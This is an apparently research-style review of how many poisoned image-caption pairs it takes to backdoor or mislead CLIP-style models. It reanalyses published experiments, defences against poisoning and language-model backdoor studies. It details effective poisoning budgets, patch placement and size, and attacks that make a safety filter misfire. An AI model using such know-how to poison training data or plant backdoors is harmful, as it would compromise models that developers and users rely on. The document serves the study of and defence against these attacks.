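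The text encoder may also be part of the explanation. When there is only one image to move, varied captions favour moving the image rather than the captions. A backdoor uses many photos and many captions, like the sheep attack by Yang and colleagues, in which either encoder could learn the false association alone. If a backdoored model fits the poison partly by moving basketball captions towards the patched photos, t·d increases and the zero-shot classifier becomes more vulnerable. The probe is unaffected because its weights don't depend on the captions.

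This might also explain why single images behaved differently. The target photo has no patch to set it apart, so training has to move the photo's own embedding. Perhaps it ends up near ordinary photos of the attacker's label, where both classifiers get it wrong. Carlini and Terzis didn't test this, but comparing the target photo's embedding with those of patched images would be a fairly direct way to check.

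*BadCLIP++* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a different setup, where an already trained CLIP model was trained further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) carried a patch. The zero-shot classifier gave the attacker's label to 97% of patched ImageNet photos, while a linear probe gave it to 0.19%, hardly more than the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

A low attack success rate under a probe doesn't mean that the probe's answers are correct, because the rate counts only answers that match the attacker's label. *BadCLIP++* also tested the same patch attack on a probe that reads digits in photos of house numbers. The attacker's label was not among its ten possible answers. The probe misread 87% of the patched images, compared with 41% of the clean ones, and gave 62% of the patched images the same digit, though the attacker hadn't chosen that digit.

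Whether 300 images are enough therefore depends partly on how the victim uses the model. The 50% success rate applies to zero-shot classification. The attack may succeed less often against a linear probe trained on the same image encoder, though Carlini and Terzis give no success rate for the probe in their text.

### From 150 images to 300

The June 2021 version of the paper gave a smaller figure for the backdoor, 150 images or 0.005% of CC3M. According to its abstract, this was enough to make the model misclassify test images with a patch. Carlini and Terzis had not yet measured how often the model gave the attacker's label. Their single-image experiments had wide margins of error even with 32 models per data point, and backdoor experiments would require more compute. They instead reported the backdoor z-score, which measures how much more similar the model's embeddings of two patched images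 are than those of two ordinary images, in standard deviations.

The 2021 headline claim was about misclassification, but it rested on the z-score, which measures similarity between embeddings. A high z-score shows that the patch strongly affects the embeddings, but not which label the patched images receive. Their embeddings could be similar to one another and still be closest to the description of a class other than the target. Different classifiers could also give the same cluster different labels, as the linear-probe results suggest.

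The final version, from 2022, reports success rates and gives 300 images, or 0.01%, as its main figure. Carlini and Terzis kept 150 images as the lowest point on the graph, and the 0.0005% in their text is presumably a miscopying of the old 0.005%. In 2021 they wrote that a backdoor in CLIP needed 200 times less poison than the 1% used in earlier attacks. At 0.01%, it needs 100 times less, and the attack works about half the time.

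## Does the budget grow with the dataset or the model? The original scaling tests

A backdoor that takes 300 patched images in a dataset of 3 million pairs might still take 300 in a dataset of 400 million, or it might take 40,000 if the required poisoning rate stays the same. Carlini and Terzis tested this by planting the same kind of backdoor in datasets and image encoders of different sizes. They measured the results with the backdoor z-score instead of the attack success rate, so how much we can learn about the budget from their tests depends on how closely that score tracks success.

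### Why they replaced the success rate

Each yes-or-no result carries little information, so estimating a success rate takes many of them. For backdoors, this requires a lot of compute because each one needs its own model.

Carlini and Terzis trained only eight models per point for the scaling tests. If a backdoor works in four of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 16% to 84%. Even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate of 63%.

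The z-score gets more out of each model because it measures how strongly the patch affects the embeddings, not just whether the label changed. To compute it, one takes many pairs of ordinary photos and finds the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings, then pastes the patch onto all the photos and does the same again. The score is the rise in average similarity, in standard deviations of the ordinary similarities:

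$$z=\frac{\text{Mean}\,[\langle f(u\oplus bd),\,f(v\oplus bd)\rangle]-\text{Mean}\,[\langle f(u),\,f(v)\rangle]}{\text{SD}\,[\langle f(u),\,f(v)\rangle]}$$

Here u and v are photos, f is the image encoder, u ⊕ bd is the photo u with the patch added, and the angle brackets stand for similarity. Dividing by the standard deviation makes different models comparable, because a rise of 0.2 is more significant in a model where ordinary similarities vary less.

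Carlini and Terzis give one example in full. In a model trained on CC3M with 0.01% of the images patched, two ordinary photos had an average similarity of about 0.1 and two patched photos had 0.78. They describe this difference of about 0.68 as five standard deviations, so one standard deviation must be about 0.14.

The formula printed in their paper divides by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.136, that would give a score of 0.68/0.0185, or about 37. None of the scores they report in the text is above 6, so they must have divided by the standard deviation, as the formula above does.

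The score also has a maximum, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. In the example model, identical embeddings for all patched photos would give a score of (1 − 0.1)/0.136, or 6.6, so a score of five is about three quarters of the maximum. Two budgets that bring the score close to the maximum will look equally effective, even if one is much larger than needed and the other is barely enough.

Precision does improve, though. With their standard encoder, all eight scores in one test lay between 5.1 and 5.9, so the average is known to within about a quarter of a point.

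### A tight cluster can have the wrong label

Carlini and Terzis justify the z-score with a graph showing that the probability of two ImageNet photos having the same label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. They conclude that the score "directly measures attack success rate".

The graph doesn't support a claim that strong. It shows photos without a patch, and the caption defines the plotted value as the chance that two photos have the same true label, while the accompanying text defines it as the chance that the model classifies them alike. Only the text's definition could apply to a backdoor, since pasting a checkerboard onto photos of a kitchen and a horse doesn't give them the same true label.

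Even if the model gives all patched photos the same label, it may not be the label the attacker intended. If the poisoned captions are about basketball but the patched photos cluster closest to "a photo of a volleyball", the z-score could be five while the attack success rate is zero.

If patched photos have an average similarity of 0.78 to one another, their average similarity to the centre of their cluster is the square root of that, 0.88. This measures how tight the cluster is. The score can't show whether the centre is near the description of a basketball, because its formula uses neither the captions nor the text encoder.

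A backdoor could also succeed with a modest score, because the patch only has to make the attacker's label rank above every other label. The photo's embedding can keep much of its original content, in which case the similarity between two patched photos will be well below 0.78.

Carlini and Terzis report both measures at one budget, 300 patched images in CC3M. The z-score was about five and the zero-shot classifier gave the attacker's label in 50% of trials, so an attack with a score of five can still fail half the time.

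This also affects how to interpret the 50%. If the score is about as steady at this budget as it was in the test where it always lay between 5.1 and 5.9, nearly every model learned to respond to the patch. The failures would then come from where the cluster lies. The cluster might be closest to another class in some models, or it might lie between classes in every model, so that the label depends on the photo. Comparing each model's score with its success rate could settle this, but the paper reports the two measures separately.

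### Three hundred images and seventy-five

The number of images needed depends on the patch's position and size. With 75 patched images in CC3M, always placing the patch in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while placing it randomly gave a score near zero. Random placement was more effective only above about 300 images. Carlini and Terzis also varied the patch's size with 75 images. A 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect, the backdoor began to work at 4 × 4, and it grew stronger up to 16 × 16, the size they used elsewhere. Larger patches brought no clear gain. The smallest budgets therefore apply to a large enough patch in a fixed position.

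To test the effect of dataset size, they kept the patch in the corner and trained on datasets ranging from 50,000 pairs to the full 3 million. They used smaller datasets because training on larger ones would have cost too much. They trained one series of models with 300 patched images in every dataset and another with 75.

| Training pairs | Poisoning rate, 75 images | z-score, 75 images | Poisoning rate, 300 images | z-score, 300 images |
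|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | high | 0.6% | high |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | beginning to fall | 0.03% | high |
| 2 million | 0.00375% | lower | 0.015% | high |
| 3 million | 0.0025% | 2.5 | 0.01% | about 5 |

With 300 poisoned images, the score stayed about the same as the clean data grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it stayed high up to about a million pairs and then dropped.

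The paper's statements about 75 images are inconsistent. Carlini and Terzis report a score of 2.5 on the full dataset, which fits the drop they describe beyond a million pairs. But they also write that the attack does equally well with 75 images and with 300, because the patch was always in the corner. That is wrong on the full dataset, where 2.5 is about half the score with 300 images. It can only be true of datasets of up to a million pairs, where both series were flat. The fixed corner explains why 75 images worked at all, since random positions gave a score near zero on the full dataset.

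They also say that adding more images helps only marginally when the patch stays in the corner, but going from 75 to 300 images roughly doubled the score. They may mean the steps from 300 up to 1,500 images, the most they tested, where the score was already close to its ceiling. By the z-score, the minimum for a strong backdoor in 3 million pairs lies somewhere between 75 and 300 images.

### Would 300 images be enough at any size?

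Carlini and Terzis infer that once the number of patched images passes a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the backdoor. In the June 2021 version they conclude that scaling up the dataset doesn't reduce the attack's success rate. In the final version they claim, more cautiously, that it doesn't prevent the attack. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks CLIP through its captions, credits them with this idea and calls it the "quantity-driven poisoning hypothesis".

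Their own results rule out the simplest version of this hypothesis, in which dataset size never matters. Seventy-five images were enough for a high score with a few hundred thousand pairs but not with 3 million, so the required budget grew with the dataset over that range. The hypothesis can still be true only if the growth stops somewhere between 75 and 300 images, and the experiment can't show that it does.

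The 300-image series did not include poisoning rates as low as those at which the 75-image series failed. With 75 images, the score was clearly lower at 0.00375% and 0.0025%, but the lowest rate tested with 300 images was 0.01%. Seventy-five images make up 0.01% of a dataset of 750,000 pairs, and at that size their score was still high too. The results therefore fit the rule that a 0.01% poisoning rate is enough just as well as the rule that 300 images are enough, regardless of dataset size.

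The two rules give the same budget for 3 million pairs, but for a dataset the size of LAION-400M they give 40,000 and 300 images, respectively. Rules in between are also possible. For example, if the required number grew with the square root of the dataset's size, 300 images in 3 million pairs would become about 3,500 in 400 million.

A direct test would put 300 patched images into datasets of 4, 8 and 12 million pairs, which gives the same rates as 75 images in 1, 2 and 3 million. If the score stayed the same as the dataset grew, the rate rule would be wrong. CC12M is about the right size for the largest dataset. The test would have taken a lot of compute, but not out of proportion to the rest of the work. Even on the larger YFCC15M, training eight backdoored models would have taken about 4,800 GPU-hours, half of what Carlini and Terzis used to measure the backdoor's success rate on CC3M.

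The single-image attack is the only one tested on more than 3 million pairs, and its results don't support the hypothesis. Its success rate was lower on YFCC15M, which could mean that the required budget grows faster than the dataset, but chance or other differences between the datasets could also explain the gap.

Either rule is plausible. The number of poisoned pairs needed might stay fixed as the dataset grows, because ordinary photos hardly ever contain a checkerboard square in the upper left corner. Adding clean pairs therefore adds few counterexamples to what the model has learned about the patch.

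But clean batches still change the weights that respond to the patch, if only incidentally, and the longer the model goes without a patched image, the more it may forget. With 75 patched images in a million pairs and batches of 1,024, one appears about every 13 batches. In 3 million pairs, one appears about every 39 batches with 75 patched images and about every ten with 300. If forgetting between appearances weakened the 75-image backdoor, then the backdoor's strength depends on how often patched images appear, and 300 would also be too few in a large enough dataset.

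A CLIP-style model trained on only 50,000 pairs has presumably learned too little to recognise most ImageNet classes. The z-score can still be high, because the model can give two patched photos similar embeddings even if it can't recognise a basketball. The flat line for 300 images therefore doesn't imply that the attack success rate would have been the same at every dataset size.

The number of training epochs may have varied too. In the June 2021 version, Carlini and Terzis describe ending a training run once results on held-out data stopped improving, which tends to happen sooner with a small dataset. If training on the larger datasets ran for more epochs, the model processed each patched image more times, which could have made up for the lower poisoning rate.

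A flat average over eight models does not rule out occasional failures. If one model in ten failed to learn the backdoor, a set of eight would contain no failures 43% of the time.

The experiment shows that a budget that starts well above the minimum doesn't have to grow in proportion to the dataset. On 50,000 pairs, 300 patched images were at least four times as many as the attack needed. That surplus absorbed most of the sixtyfold growth in clean data. Whether the attack would work at 400 million pairs depends on how much surplus was left at 3 million, which is unknown.

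### Larger encoders are easier to backdoor

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the image encoder, again using eight models per point and again testing nothing larger than their standard size.

| Parameters in the image encoder | z-score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never backdoored |
| 5 million | sometimes 5.4, sometimes 0.3 |
| 30 million | always between 5.1 and 5.9 |

Capacity is a likely explanation. A small encoder has to use its few parameters for features that help with many images, such as the shapes of common objects. Learning a patch that appears in one image in 10,000 lowers the total loss very little, so a small encoder may never learn it. A larger encoder can also learn rare patterns. The larger encoders were also more accurate, so a developer who chose a smaller model to avoid the problem would give up accuracy.

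Some of the 5-million-parameter encoders learned the backdoor about as well as the largest encoder did, while others hardly learned it at all. If backdoors in CLIP are generally all-or-nothing, an average z-score is easy to misread. The average of 2.5 for 75 images in CC3M could mean either that all eight models had a half-strength backdoor or that three or four had a full-strength one and the others had almost none. In the second case, 75 images would be enough for an attacker willing to accept less than even odds of a strong backdoor.

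The test shows that encoder size matters, but not how many poisoned images each size requires, because Carlini and Terzis report no experiment that varied the encoder and the number of patched images together. Perhaps an encoder with a million parameters would learn the patch from 3,000 images, and one with 300 million would learn it from 75. Developers who collect more data usually train larger models on it. The larger dataset may make the backdoor harder to plant and the larger encoder may make it easier, and the original tests don't show which effect would be stronger.

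### The near-constant budget for language models

The best evidence for a fixed count comes from language models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings. The larger models trained on more text, with amounts ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). To separate the effects of model size and data, they also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount. In graphs published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, the 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after processing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whichever amount of text it trained on. The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 after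 the trigger phrase already meant visibly degraded text, and with 250 documents the rise was above 200 for every model size. These experiments make a fixed count for CLIP more plausible because they show that a network can learn a rare trigger from a set number of examples even as the clean data grows, but they aren't evidence about CLIP itself. A poisoned document contained 400 to 900 gibberish tokens, each of which the model had to predict, whereas a patched image gives CLIP one caption to match. The language models processed each document about once, whereas CLIP may process a pair up to 30 times. Making a model produce gibberish is also easy compared with moving a photo closer to one class description than to 999 others.

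The number 250 also doesn't hold for all language models. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately, in 161 runs that fine-tuned (further trained) one finished model. Whether a run acquired the backdoor depended on the number and not the share. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. The number didn't affect how strong an acquired backdoor was, which resembles the all-or-nothing scores of the 5-million-parameter image encoders. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 250 documents had no effect at any of three model sizes when the planted behaviour was more complex and had to survive later training.

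Adding clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to answer in German whenever the user is called Michael. With poisoned examples alone, one of the models never answered in German. As the researchers added clean examples to the same poisoned set, its rate of German answers to prompts with the name rose to 98.7%. Something similar must be true of CLIP at the extreme. If every training image carried the patch, the patch wouldn't help match images to captions, so nothing in training would push the model to learn it.

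## Experiments on half a million to six million pairs by researchers building defences

Researchers who propose a defence for CLIP first have to show that the attack works without it, so their papers repeat Carlini and Terzis's experiments most often. *CleanCLIP* tries to remove a backdoor from a finished model by training it further on clean pairs. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) tests that method on models trained with an additional loss. Three other defences, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP, try to stop the model from learning the poison at all. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman introduced RoCLIP in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* and SafeCLIP in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2024). OTCCLIP comes from *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning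 with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*.

All five papers used a ResNet-50 image encoder and a Transformer text encoder, as Carlini and Terzis had, and trained mainly on CC3M or part of it. But these researchers ran the attacks to test defences, and a defence is hard to demonstrate against an attack that works half the time, so they mostly chose poisoning budgets large enough for the attack to succeed almost always.

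### Fifteen hundred patched images

The main backdoor tests in *CleanCLIP* used 1,500 patched images with captions that mentioned "banana". To test whether the amount of clean data mattered, the researchers kept the same 1,500 images and trained one model each on 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs, for 64 epochs in batches of 128. They then pasted the patch onto the 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set and counted how many the model labelled "banana", excluding photos of real bananas. Each trial was therefore one test photo, and each success rate comes from a single model.

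Verma and colleagues used the same budget on CC3M. They also trained on 6 million pairs from CC12M, with twice as many patched images.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Patched images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CleanCLIP* | 500,000 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 99.73% |
| *CleanCLIP* | 1.5 million | 1,500 | 0.1% | 98.85% |
| *CleanCLIP* | 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.94% |
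| Verma and colleagues | 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.88% |
| Verma and colleagues | 6 million | 3,000 | 0.05% | 99.98% |
| SafeCLIP | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | 100% |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 100% |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million | 5,000 | 0.5% | 93.25% |

Every poisoning rate in the table is at least five times the 0.01% used in the original headline attack. The results confirm that the backdoor works, but they can't show how few poisoned pairs would be enough.

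These experiments also don't show whether the number of poisoned pairs or the poisoning rate matters. Like the 300-image series in the original dataset-size test, the *CleanCLIP* series started with more poison than the attack needed and still had plenty at 3 million pairs. Verma and colleagues doubled the number of patched images when they doubled the dataset, so the rate was the same for both models.

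The small differences between the three *CleanCLIP* models don't track dataset size. With 50,000 test photos, the margin of error from the choice of photos is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the model trained on 1.5 million pairs really was slightly less vulnerable than the other two. This difference is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

The baselines make it unlikely that, with larger budgets and longer training, the backdoor takes hold in half of all models and fails in the rest, which is one reading of Carlini and Terzis's 50%. If each model had an even chance of learning the backdoor, the first five models in the table would all have learned it only about 3% of the time. Selection weakens this evidence, though, because researchers who need a working attack have little reason to publish a baseline in which it failed. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports adjusting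 the poisoning rate to get working attacks, using 0.05% for the patch but 0.15% for other kinds of trigger, which it says would otherwise fail. Yet in *CleanCLIP* two of those other triggers, a pattern blended into the whole image and a slight warping of it, succeeded more than 99% of the time at 0.05%.

### Seventy-five images can be enough

One set of baselines did go below the original budget. The researchers behind *CleanCLIP* also trained CC3M models with fewer patched images:

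| Patched images in CC3M | Poisoning rate | Success in *CleanCLIP* | Result in Carlini and Terzis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0025% | 95.26% | z-score of 2.5; success not measured |
| 300 | 0.01% | 98.1% | 50% success |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.94% | below 80% success, as *BadCLIP* reads the graph |

The attack worked almost twice as often with a quarter of the 300 poisoned images (0.01% of the dataset) used in the original experiment. Fewer than 300 images can therefore be enough to backdoor a CLIP-style model, even on the same dataset with the same kind of encoder.

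Verma and colleagues later credited Carlini and Terzis with a success rate of at least 80% from 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million. Carlini and Terzis reported only a z-score for 75 pairs, and *CleanCLIP* reported the high success rate.

The result is more surprising if the patch's position varied from image to image, because in Carlini and Terzis's tests, 75 images with a randomly placed patch gave a z-score near zero. The earlier models were probably trained with randomly placed patches, since Verma and colleagues placed theirs randomly in each image and say they followed *CleanCLIP*'s settings.

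Longer training probably explains part of the difference. Training for 64 epochs presents 75 patched images a total of 4,800 times, compared with 2,250 times for 30 epochs. Smaller batches may also help, because a poisoned pair has more influence on a training step when it makes up 1/128 of the batch instead of 1/1,024. The captions probably made the task easier too, since phrases such as "a photo of a banana" are closer to the zero-shot classifier's descriptions than Carlini and Terzis's captions were, and "banana" is a common word in CC3M. The *CleanCLIP* experiments didn't vary these settings one at a time, so they can't show which mattered most.

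These results do weaken one explanation for the low z-scores in the original test, that the model forgets the patch between appearances. With 75 patched images in 3 million pairs and batches of 128, a patched image appears about once every 310 batches, compared with about once every 39 in the original test. The model still learned the backdoor, so a long gap between appearances doesn't by itself prevent it.

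A few other baselines used small numbers of patched images. The main RoCLIP experiment put 150 among 1 million pairs and tested the model on 300 patched ImageNet photos. A smaller experiment in the same paper used 90 among 100,000 pairs. SafeCLIP's tests included COCO, a collection of everyday photos with captions, at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. That would be about 40 images if SafeCLIP used as many COCO pairs as the OTCCLIP experiments, which had about 80,000.

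| Experiment | Training pairs | Patched images | Poisoning rate | Presentations | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCLIP, on COCO | about 80,000 | 40 | 0.05% | 1,920 | 31% |
| RoCLIP, small test | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% | 2,700 | 37.5% or 42.3% |
| RoCLIP, main test | 1 million | 150 | 0.015% | 3,600 | 78% |
| *CleanCLIP* | 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | 4,800 | 95.26% |

(The RoCLIP paper gives two different figures for what appears to be the same small test.)

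The first two rows have the highest poisoning rates but the weakest backdoors, so the rate alone doesn't determine whether the attack works. Forty poisoned images failed more often than not at a rate of 0.05%, while 75 nearly always succeeded at a twentieth of that rate. A rate of 0.01% therefore can't be enough in every dataset, because in a small one it amounts to a handful of images.

The success rate rises with the number of presentations in these four rows, but that pattern doesn't always hold either. Carlini and Terzis's 300 images produced 9,000 presentations and a success rate of only 50%. The smaller datasets also produced weaker models, which may not have connected the attacker's label with its description well enough for the zero-shot test to register a success. The COCO figure needs some caution because the OTCCLIP paper reports exactly the same 31.0% success rate for its baseline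 on COCO, but gives the poisoning rate as 5%, a hundred times higher.

### Sixteen target images in one model

In the RoCLIP paper's test of single-image poisoning, an undefended model gave 15 of 16 target images the attacker's label, a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 40% in the original work. The researchers trained the model on 1 million pairs from CC3M, for 24 epochs in batches of 512. They gave each target image its own randomly chosen wrong label and paired the image with 50 captions naming that label.

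The researchers describe Carlini and Terzis's measure as the share of 32 models in which the attack succeeded, and estimate that it took 3,200 GPU-hours. To save most of that time, they poisoned 16 images in one model. They expect this to give a success rate "at least as high" as the original measure, and higher still because their dataset was a third of the size.

They don't state why counting images should raise the figure. A possible reason is that the model trains on the poison for all 16 images, 800 pairs in total, and false captions for one image may make it easier to mislabel another.

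The change in counting has no such effect on its own. If each target image independently has a 40% chance of being mislabelled, then on average 40% of the targets in a single model will be mislabelled, and 40% of models with one target each will mislabel it. Carlini and Terzis also put several targets in each model, so the two methods are more alike than the RoCLIP paper suggests.

Results from one model can't be used to estimate how much the success rate varies between training runs. The 95% confidence interval for 15 successes out of 16 is about 72% to 99%, but it only accounts for variation in the choice of images and labels. If this training run happened to be unusually easy to poison, the attack would have been more likely to succeed on all 16 images.

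The larger number of poisoned pairs is a more obvious reason for the high success rate. Each target had 50 poisoned pairs, or 0.005% of the dataset, compared with three, or 0.0001%, in the original attack. Over 24 epochs, the model processed each target image 1,200 times, compared with 90 in the original attack.

The same success rate appears in the two later papers:

| Experiment | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, undefended |
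|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 1 million | 800 (50 per image) | 0.08% (0.005% per image) | 93.75% |
| SafeCLIP | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | 93.75% |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 93.75% |
| SafeCLIP, on COCO | about 80,000 | 40 | 0.05% | 62.5% |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million | 500 or 5,000 | 0.05% or 0.5% | 93.75% |

The OTCCLIP paper gives both rates for the same experiment, so its budget is uncertain by a factor of ten.

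The three results on 1 million pairs may not be independent. RoCLIP's and OTCCLIP's undefended models have the same zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy, to the decimal place, on all ten test datasets. SafeCLIP's has the same accuracy on the three datasets its paper lists. Yet the reported training lengths are 24, 32 and 48 epochs respectively. Separate training runs would almost never match so closely, so the later papers probably reused at least the accuracy figures from the first. The 93.75% might then be one experiment reported three times, although the stated budgets differ.

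SafeCLIP's result on COCO may be the only one close to the original count. *Better Safe than Sorry* gives 0.05% as the dataset's poisoning rate before filtering, so the figure seems to cover all the poison. That would be 40 of 80,000 pairs, or two or three for each of the 16 targets, and 10 of the 16 attacks succeeded. But if each target had its own 0.05%, as the RoCLIP paper's way of counting would imply, each attack used 40 pairs. Even two or three pairs are a much larger share of 80,000 than of 3 million.

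RoCLIP's small test apparently used 15 poisoned pairs per target among 100,000 pairs, for 30 epochs, and succeeded 75% of the time. Carlini and Terzis used the same number of poisoned pairs and epochs on the much larger YFCC15M and succeeded 20% of the time. The comparison is rough because the datasets and batch sizes also differed, but the lower rate is what one would expect if clean data dilutes the effect of a few poisoned pairs aimed at a single image.

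### How far the defences raised the budget

*CleanCLIP* trains the backdoored model further on 100,000 clean pairs. It adds a second loss that pulls each image's embedding towards the embedding of an altered copy, and does the same for each caption and a reworded copy. This encourages the model to represent an image by its content rather than by the false caption it was paired with in the poisoned data.

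On CC3M, cleaning reduced the success rate from 95.26% to 2.38% with 75 patched images and from 99.94% to 7.7% with 1,500. To succeed even 10% of the time after cleaning, an attacker would therefore have needed more than 1,500 images, at least 20 times as many as were enough without it. Cleaning was less effective on the smaller datasets. With 1,500 patched images, the success rate after cleaning was 10.91% for 1.5 million pairs and 24.66% for 500,000, although the rates before cleaning were all close to 100%.

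Verma and colleagues found that this protection depends on how the model was originally trained. When the initial training on poisoned data also used the loss that compares images and captions with altered copies of themselves, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time, and the backdoor became harder to remove. For the model trained on 6 million pairs, lowering the attack's success rate to 5% reduced ImageNet accuracy from 23.86% to 13.05%. With ordinary CLIP training, removing the backdoor did not reduce accuracy.

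They also tested cleaning data that contained some poison. With five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, ordinary CLIP models that kept their accuracy still gave the attacker's label to about 30% to 50% of patched photos. Preserving an existing backdoor may therefore take far fewer poisoned pairs than planting one.

In every third epoch of training, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the most similar one from a changing pool of other captions. A photo of a cat is unlikely to be closest to a caption about basketball, so the false pair loses much of its influence. With 50 captions per target, this reduced the single-image success rate from 93.75% to 12.5%, or two images out of 16.

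With a stronger version of the defence, which replaced captions every second epoch, 12.5% of attacks still succeeded when the poisoning rate was 1%. That rate appears to mean 10,000 poisoned captions per target, 200 times the number that had nearly always worked without a defence. If all 16 targets had that many, the poison made up roughly 15% of the training data, not 1%. For the patch backdoor, the largest attack the paper reports used 150 images in 1 million pairs, and the defence cut its success rate from 78% to zero.

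Much of RoCLIP's effect against small numbers of poisoned pairs may come from a simpler part of the defence, which crops, recolours and blurs images during training and changes words in captions. In the test on 100,000 pairs, these changes alone reduced backdoor success from 42.3% to 0.33% and single-image success from 75% to 12.5%. The undefended models were trained without them, so an attacker may need more poisoned pairs against a developer who routinely alters training images. Altering images doesn't seem to protect against larger numbers of poisoned pairs, since Verma and colleagues' additional loss also used altered images and an attack with 1,500 patched images still succeeded.

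SafeCLIP is designed to identify suspicious pairs before the model learns from them. It first trains on images and captions separately, then applies the usual CLIP loss only to pairs whose image and caption already have similar embeddings. The filtering has to happen early because, after one epoch at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a standard model had fitted the poisoned pairs so well that their image-caption similarity no longer distinguished them from clean pairs.

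The researchers assume that an attacker can poison at most 0.05% of the data for a single-image attack and 0.15% for a backdoor. Within those limits, SafeCLIP reduced the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 0.3% on CC3M and its 1-million-pair subset. Defeating SafeCLIP must therefore take more poisoned pairs than the limits allow, but the experiments can't show how many more.

OTCCLIP also replaces captions during training, but it compares parts of the image with individual words instead of comparing one embedding of the whole image with one of the whole caption. It reduced the success rate of both attacks to 0% on 1 million pairs. The single-image attack therefore failed with either 500 or 5,000 poisoned pairs, depending on which of the paper's poisoning rates is right.

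The older defences did worse in these tests than in their own papers. Single-image attacks succeeded against RoCLIP 56.25% of the time and against SafeCLIP 6.25% of the time, whereas *Better Safe than Sorry* reports 0% for both on a dataset of the same size. A higher poisoning rate or longer training might explain the gap. RoCLIP's developers stopped training after 24 epochs partly to limit the poison's effect.

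## Four hundred million pairs: the poisoned LAION-400M model

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs, but nearly all experiments on poisoning CLIP-style models have used 15 million or fewer, under 4% as many. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* contains the exception. The paper is mostly about how an attacker could get poisoned pairs into public datasets, but it also reports training one model on a poisoned copy of LAION-400M to see whether the pairs would work. The copy contained 1,000 poisoned pairs for each of ten chosen images, and the model gave six of those images the attacker's label.

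### One model, twenty images

The researchers used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. This Vision Transformer cuts an image into squares 32 pixels wide and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has about 88 million parameters, roughly three times as many as Carlini and Terzis's standard encoder. The researchers trained the model for 32 epochs in batches of 3,072 on 16 GPUs. Because a run of this size is expensive, they put all their attacks into the same model.

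Ten of the attacks aimed at targeted misclassification. The researchers assumed that an attacker could change the images in the dataset but not the captions, so they kept the existing captions. For the label "apple", they took 1,000 pairs whose captions contained the word and, in their own copy of the data, replaced every image with the same unrelated photo. They did the same for nine other labels, with one photo for each.

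Replacing images could make the attack easier or harder than adding new pairs. In CC3M, a copied caption's original photo helped hold the caption's embedding in place, but here that photo was gone. Still, when 1,000 captions share one photo, moving the photo's embedding is the simpler way to lower the loss. Searching for a word also picks up its other meanings, so captions containing "apple" must include many about phones and laptops.

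The labels in the CC3M experiments were random, but here a label qualified only if it appeared in at least 1,000 of the captions available to the attacker, which favours common words. The 60% success rate is therefore a poor guide for an attacker who wants a photo labelled as an obscure dog breed.

The other ten attacks tried to make the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless images as unsafe. The researchers gave each image 1,000 captions from pairs that LAION-400M's metadata marks as unsafe. The appendix reports success for 90% of the images, or nine of ten, but the main text gives "above 90%", which could only mean all ten.

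Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the source code what the filter does. It computes a CLIP embedding of each generated image and compares it with stored embeddings of 17 sexual concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter blocks the image if its cosine similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold.

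Making the filter block a photo is easier than making a zero-shot classifier mislabel it. Suppose a photo of a teapot has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a teapot", and poisoning raises its similarity to one of the blocked concepts from 0.10 to 0.23. The filter now blocks the photo, but a classifier would still label it "teapot". The poisoned pairs for each of the ten images may also have strengthened the attack on the other nine, because all 10,000 pairs trained the model to associate harmless pictures with the same kind of caption. In the misclassification attack, each label had only its own 1,000 pairs.

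The researchers can't have attacked the exact filter that ships with Stable Diffusion. According to Rando and colleagues, that filter uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder, whose embeddings are 768 numbers long, while a standard ViT-B/32 produces 512. The researchers must have rebuilt the filter around their own model. They don't say whether they kept the thresholds or how many of the ten images a clean model would have flagged. A clean model would probably have flagged few or none, but the real filter does make such mistakes. It blocked 8 of 15 generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit.

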